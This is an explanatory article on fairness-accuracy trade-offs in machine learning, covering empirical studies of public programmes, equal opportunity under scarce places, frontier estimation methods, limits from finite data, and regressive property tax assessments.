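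The strength of these arguments depends on the decision. A false positive for a place on a training course does little harm and may raise the person's chances later, so the case for parity is fairly strong. The case is much weaker for mortgages, where a false positive gives someone a loan they can't afford. A policy-maker may also do better to help the disadvantaged group directly, for example by guaranteeing its loans or lowering its interest rates. This changes how many people can repay instead of only changing whom the lender accepts.

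## 2021 to 2026: how large the cost is in real data

The cost of fairness can be zero or very large depending on the population, so we can't tell from theory alone how much accuracy a real organisation would lose. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured the loss for four programmes that use predictions to decide whom to help, and in all four it was too small to matter in practice. Nature Machine Intelligence published their study, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, in 2021.

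### Four public programmes

Each programme has room for a fixed number of people, buildings or projects, and wants to use its places where the need is greatest.

| Programme | Predicted need | Places | Share in need | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
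| Support for students, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students who are much older than their classmates, and others |
| Help with classroom fundraising, United States | Missing the funding goal within four months | 1,000 | 24% | Schools with more and with fewer poor pupils |

The first three came from projects with government agencies. For the fourth, Rodolfa and colleagues used public records from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for supplies, and imagined a service that could help 1,000 requests at risk of not being funded every two months.

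They wanted each programme to reach the same share of those in need in both groups. This share is the true positive rate, so the criterion is equal opportunity. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of places that go to people in need. With a fixed number of places, precision also determines the error rate, because moving a place from someone who doesn't need it to someone who does removes one false positive and one false negative. But precision changes much more than the error rate does. El Salvador's programme has 10,000 places for about 300,000 students a year, so losing one point of precision means missing another 100 future dropouts but raises the error rate by less than 0.07 points.

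As a remedy, Rodolfa and colleagues used a separate threshold for each group. They went down each group's ranking until they had filled all the places and reached the same share of those in need in both groups. They set this division of places using data from one period and applied it in the next, because a real programme can't know in advance who will need help.

Before the adjustment, the true positive rate in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people. In El Salvador the disparity was as large as 250%. Separate thresholds greatly reduced the disparities in all four programmes. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in each, and no change was statistically significant. In an early test of many models for Johnson County, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points. The result also held over several years and when the number of places varied.

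In a programme with 500 places, one percentage point of precision is five people. The study had only five to ten test periods per programme, so it could have missed a loss of about that size, though few would call that loss serious. A bigger worry is that jail bookings also reflect whom the police choose to arrest, so the problem of biased labels arises here too.

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, compared group thresholds with other remedies on four public policy problems. The other remedies were removing the protected attribute, resampling the training data in six ways, choosing separate models for each group, and training with a constraint by Zafar and colleagues that equalises error rates. Group thresholds consistently removed the disparities, while many of the other methods gave inconsistent results.

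Zafar's method equalises the true positive rates at its own threshold, but a programme that takes the 500 highest scores uses a different threshold, where the rates can differ again. In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues found that taking the top 500 from Zafar's method was no fairer than taking the top 500 from an ordinary model.

Neither study tested Menon and Williamson's rule separately, because when group membership is known, it selects the same people as group thresholds. For equal opportunity, the rule only rescales the target probabilities within each group, so their order stays the same. The true positive rate can only rise as a programme goes further down a group's list, so only one division of the places gives both groups the same rate.

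### When places are scarce

A lender sets its threshold according to how much each kind of mistake costs it, but a programme with 500 places has to set its threshold so that exactly 500 people are above it, however much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove that when the number of places is fixed, minimising any standard loss means reaching as many people in need as possible.

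Moving a place from one group to the other reduces the expected number of successes by the difference between two people's target probabilities. If the last person selected in group 0 has a 50% chance of needing help and the first person left out of group 1 has a 49% chance, moving the place loses only 0.01 of a success on average. Later moves lose more, as on the fairness frontier.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small losses they found. A programme with few places selects only from the top of the ranking, where many people on both sides of the threshold are in need, so a small shift in the thresholds may be enough to equalise the rates. The predictions may also have been about equally good for both groups. They didn't test either explanation, but they expect larger losses where places are more plentiful or the features are much less informative about one group.

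Scarcity doesn't keep the loss small if the second condition fails. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom are in need, and a programme has 100 places. The features identify everyone in need in group 1 but give no information about who is in need in group 0, so each person there has a 10% chance of being in need.

| Rule | Places for group 0 | Places for group 1 | People in need reached |
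|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Equal opportunity | 91 | 9 | 18 |

Under equal opportunity, the programme must give group 0 ten places for every one it gives group 1, because it takes ten random picks to find one person in need. It reaches about 9% of those in need in each group. The loss grows as need becomes rarer. If only 10 people in each group were in need and the programme had 10 places, it would reach 10 people without a constraint and 0.2 on average under equal opportunity.

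Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the price of equal opportunity has no upper limit in such cases. They also show that if base rates are equal and a programme can identify more high-risk people in one group, equal opportunity gives the other group at least as high a selection rate. Equal opportunity is then a stricter requirement than demographic parity, although it is usually expected to have the lower cost.

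They propose two criteria that limit the loss in people reached. Proportional fairness, which they adapt from economics, maximises the product of the numbers of people reached in each group when the groups are equally large. "Achievable" equal opportunity compares the number reached in each group with the number the programme could have reached by giving that group every place. In the example, these numbers are 10 for group 0 and 100 for group 1. Both criteria divide the places equally here, and the programme reaches 55 people. With two equally large groups, both guarantee that the programme reaches at least half as many people as it could without a constraint.

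The achievable version sets a lower standard for the group about which the programme has less information. In the example, half of those in need in group 1 get help, compared with a twentieth of those in need in group 0. This may be the best use of the places today, but it also lets a programme count as fair without collecting better information about group 0, even though collecting it would help that group more.

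### Why small gaps cost little

The theory predicts small losses when many people are near the threshold and the gap between the groups is modest. Suppose two groups are equally large, and target probabilities in group 0 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Group 1 has the same probabilities lowered by 0.1, with negative values set to zero. A threshold of 0.5 selects 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1.

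Thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45 select 45% of each group. This reverses the decisions for 5% of the people in each group, whose target probabilities are on average 0.025 from the ordinary threshold. By the frontier formula, accuracy falls by 2 × 0.025 × 5 = 0.25 percentage points, from 75.25% to 75%.

The base rates in this population are 50% and 40.5%. If the features predicted the target perfectly and these base rates were unchanged, parity would lower accuracy by half the 9.5-point gap, or 4.75 points. That is 19 times the loss with the actual features, because every decision reversed to achieve parity would then certainly be wrong.

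For two equally large groups whose target probabilities are spread evenly around the threshold,

loss of accuracy = gap² / (4 × density)

where the density is 1 if each band of target probabilities 0.01 wide contains 1% of the group. The gap appears twice because a larger gap means reversing more decisions and also going further from the threshold to find them. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the loss. In Broward County the unconstrained rule left a gap of 22 points, which would cost nearly five times as much as a gap of 10 points if everything else were the same.

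The formula includes the density because a lender doesn't have to move its thresholds as far when many people are close to them. As predictions improve, people's scores usually move away from the thresholds, toward 0 or 1. This lowers the density, so the cost of demographic parity can rise.

A theorem by Sakata and Fukuchi from June 2026 describes the same trade-off starting from exact parity. If a lender relaxes the requirement to a permitted gap δ, then

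accuracy at δ = accuracy at exact parity + average over the population of |2η − 1| × r

where r again marks the people whose decisions change. In the uniform example, permitting a gap of 5 points moves the thresholds to 0.525 and 0.475. The lender regains 0.19 of the 0.25 points it had lost. The theorem covers any rule with a threshold for each group that moves toward 0.5 as the requirement relaxes, including rules that use transformed features.

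Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that the trade-off is more "efficient" when target probabilities cluster near the thresholds for exact parity, meaning that accuracy recovers quickly when the requirement is relaxed. The total loss of accuracy under exact parity can still be high. Suppose everyone whose decision changes in the uniform example had a target probability very close to 0.55 in group 0 or 0.45 in group 1. Permitting a gap of 5 points would then regain 0.25 points of accuracy instead of 0.19, but exact parity would reduce accuracy by 0.5 points instead of 0.25. A lender that needs exact parity would do better if these people's target probabilities were all close to 0.5. Sakata and Fukuchi's training method also rewards accurate predictions, which makes the network less likely to improve the trade-off at the expense of overall accuracy.

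### Estimating the frontier

A company can measure the accuracy and fairness of the classifiers it has trained, but those classifiers may fall well short of the best achievable trade-off. In 2023 Hao Wang and colleagues proposed calling discrimination "aleatoric" if it is inherent in the data distribution, so that even the best possible model faces the trade-off, and "epistemic" if it comes from choices made in developing the model. A company can reduce epistemic discrimination by training a better model. They found that the best existing methods had already removed most of it on standard tabular datasets.

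In 2024, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt evaluated thousands of models on tabular data and found that no other method they tested gave a better trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates than the simple one of adjusting an accurate model's decisions separately for each group. Earlier comparisons had often been misleading because the methods started from different underlying models or satisfied the fairness requirement to different degrees.

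Sakata and Fukuchi's results are more mixed. They scored each method by how much of the range of good trade-offs it covered. On three of their four datasets, at least one method that builds fairness into training scored higher than thresholds on ordinary features. But those methods require training a new network for each level of fairness, and the scores varied a lot between runs.

Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq, Jean-François Ton and Yang Liu avoided the repeated training in 2024 with a single network that takes the desired trade-off as an input. A company can trace an approximate curve for its own data by changing that input, and the method also estimates how uncertain the curve is. Sakata and Fukuchi note that such a network may need to be about twice as wide as an ordinary one, and in their tests it scored lower than group thresholds on all four datasets. The curve shows what one network can achieve,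 so the true frontier may be better.

Sharma and colleagues estimate the frontier itself, without training a fair classifier. Their method needs only each person's target probability and group. It doesn't use the features, or even the actual outcomes, because the probabilities already give the expected number of mistakes. Take these eight applicants:

| | Target probabilities | Accepted at 0.5 | Accepted under parity |
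|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.52, 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Group 1 | 0.8, 0.45, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 2 |

Accepting the applicant at 0.9 adds 0.1 expected mistakes, refusing the one at 0.45 adds 0.45, and so on. At a threshold of 0.5, the total is 2.03 expected mistakes out of eight, an error rate of 25.4%. Thresholds of 0.56 and 0.44 give equal selection rates and an error rate of 27.1%. Parity therefore raises the estimated error rate by about 1.75 points.

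With real data, Sharma and colleagues split the sample at random. They use one part to estimate the group sizes and, from those, the thresholds for a given λ. They use the other part to estimate the error rate and the gap at those thresholds. They then adjust λ and repeat until the gap is close to the one they want. They prove that λ never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population, which keeps the search short. For equal opportunity, the limit is the number of people with positive targets in whichever group has more of them, divided by the size of the whole population.

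The method assumes that the target probabilities are correct and vary continuously, with no clusters of people at exactly the same value. Under these conditions, the estimates converge on the true values as the sample grows. The guarantees for a limited sample are conservative. For 95% confidence that the error rate is within one percentage point, the theorem requires about 860,000 people in the second part of the sample alone. In practice, far fewer are usually enough, since with fixed thresholds and 10,000 people the standard error is at most half a percentage point. The guarantees also apply to a λ fixed in advance, but the search selects λ from the data. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest ways to address it.

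Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on images for which they averaged many people's labels, and on census income records with probabilities from a logistic regression. Their curve showed lower error than almost every competing method at the same level of fairness, and it varied least between runs. The exception was MIFPO, whose curve for demographic parity was usually lower. They explain that MIFPO computes a different lower bound, which may be well below the true frontier.

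A correct estimate should produce a curve below all the competitors, but wrong probabilities can do the same. If a model reports 0.9 for people whose true probability is 0.8, the estimated error for them is 10% instead of 20%, which no real classifier could match. Averaging too few labels has a similar effect. For images on which people are evenly divided, using three labels per image would give an estimated error of 25% on average, although the true figure is 50%. The artificial data are therefore the most convincing test, because their probabilities are exact. The curve for the census records is only as reliable as the logistic regression.

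### What limited data add

A real lender has to estimate the frontier from a sample. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show that the estimation errors can affect one group more than the other. They study linear regression and use a single model for everyone, as lenders often do for legal reasons. Fairness here means that the two groups have similar prediction errors.

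Suppose a model has one feature with the same spread in both groups, and the best slope is 1 for the red group and 3 for the blue group. If the lender gives both groups equal weight, the best common slope is 2, which adds 1² = 1 to each group's mean squared error. Now suppose the lender estimates the slope as 2.1 because its sample is limited. The extra error becomes 1.1² = 1.21 for the red group and 0.9² = 0.81 for the blue group. The average rises by only 0.01, so the lender may think it has hit its target almost exactly, even though the red group is worse off than intended and the blue group is better off.

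This error can arise even if the lender knows both groups' best slopes. The common slope also depends on how much the feature varies in each group, which the lender may misjudge from a sample. If the feature's variance appears 20% larger in the red group than in the blue one, the estimated common slope falls from 2 to 1.91. The shift is proportional to the difference between the groups' slopes, so it disappears if both groups need the same model.

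Fallah and colleagues derive how a lender should collect its data. If it already knows how the features vary, for example from a large pool of applications, it should collect more repayment records from groups that have noisier outcomes or more weight in its objective. If it doesn't know this and the groups need very different models, it should collect similar numbers of records from each. They also prove that the estimated frontier approaches the true one at every point as both samples grow, with an error roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the sample size.

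The Johnson County programme shows that choosing a separate model for each group can work badly when one group is small. Rodolfa and colleagues tried picking the best model separately for white, Black and Hispanic people. Only about 11% of the people were Hispanic, and the model picked for them tended to perform worse than expected. The programme therefore reserved too few places for Hispanic people and reached fewer of those in need than planned. A single model with separate thresholds for each group was more reliable. When Rodolfa and colleagues resampled the data so that more than 20% of people were Hispanic, the two approaches performed about equally well.

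In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) makes broader claims about the limits of fairness. Than derives a lower limit on overall error for each ratio of one group's error rate to the other's, where a ratio of 1 means parity. For example, if the lowest possible error is 20% in one group and 5% in the other, equal error rates require an overall error of at least 20%. If the groups are the same size, the best unconstrained classifier has an overall error of 12.5%.

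Than concludes that whenever some error is unavoidable, every rule is "either bad or unfair". This conclusion is too strong. If the lowest possible error is 20% in both groups, the most accurate rule already has equal error rates, so requiring them does not reduce accuracy.

A second theorem concerns learning from a limited sample when a perfect classifier exists. For any learning method and sample size, there is a population for which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. Equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which is also above 1/4, so the theorem doesn't rule out parity. The population can also differ with the sample size, so the theorem doesn't show that unfairness persists in any one population as data accumulate.

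Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. This argument relies on a constant c that keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large when one group's error is close to zero. The constant affects only how one measures unfairness after training, so a stricter choice can't make the classifier harder to learn. The third theorem is more useful in practice. It applies the first lower bound to a restricted set of models and shows that a model too simple to describe one group can create a conflict between accuracy and equal errors, even with unlimited data. A richer model can remove this conflict, but the cost of fairness in Menon and Williamson's sense would remain.

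### Property taxes: improving both at once

American counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, which is supposed to match the market price, but they tend to assess cheap homes too high and expensive homes too low. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering about 95% of counties, and found this pattern in 98% of those counties.

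Fairness here means that all owners pay the same share of their home's value in tax. Suppose a county with a 1% tax assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. The first owner pays 1.2% of the home's value and the second pays 0.9%. One standard measure, the price-related differential, is the average ratio of assessment to price (here 1.05) divided by the ratio of total assessments to total prices (here 0.95). The result is about 1.11, and assessors treat anything above 1.03 as regressive.

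Smith and colleagues first compared two simple models in each of 2,059 counties. One used three characteristics of a home, such as its size and age, and the other used every characteristic available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and in 907 of these both improved.

That comparison starts from a deliberately weak model, so Smith and colleagues also tried to improve on real assessments. They added public census data about each neighbourhood, excluding race, to a model based on the county's current assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and the other nine showed a trade-off. On average, the new models lowered assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. The researchers caution that these are neighbourhood averages and may not hold for individual Black homeowners.

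Such joint improvements are possible because the existing assessments are below the frontier. In a 2019 survey of assessors' offices, only 16% used regression-based models, even though researchers have repeatedly found them more accurate than the alternatives. An assessor who knows little about a home has to guess close to the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Better information moves the estimates toward the true prices, which reduces both problems.

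For the best possible prediction of a home's price on a logarithmic scale, accuracy and regressivity are linked exactly. If the features explain 80% of the variation in log prices, the ratio of assessment to price falls by about 13% on average when the price doubles. If new features raise the explained share to 90%, the mean squared error halves, and so does regressivity, measured as the slope of the logarithm of this ratio against the logarithm of price. In this setting the fairness measure is almost another measure of accuracy, which helps explain why trade-offs were so rare.

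Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee greater fairness, however. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals usually make assessments more accurate by correcting ones that were too high, but if most of the corrections go to expensive homes, the tax becomes more regressive.

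A trade-off also remains once an assessor has used all the available information. With features that explain 80% of the variation in prices, the assessor could remove the remaining regressivity by stretching the estimates away from the average, lowering assessments for cheap homes and raising them for expensive ones. This would increase the mean squared error by 25%. Smith and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the methods that counties use now, and say that trade-offs may be more common where assessors are already close to the frontier.
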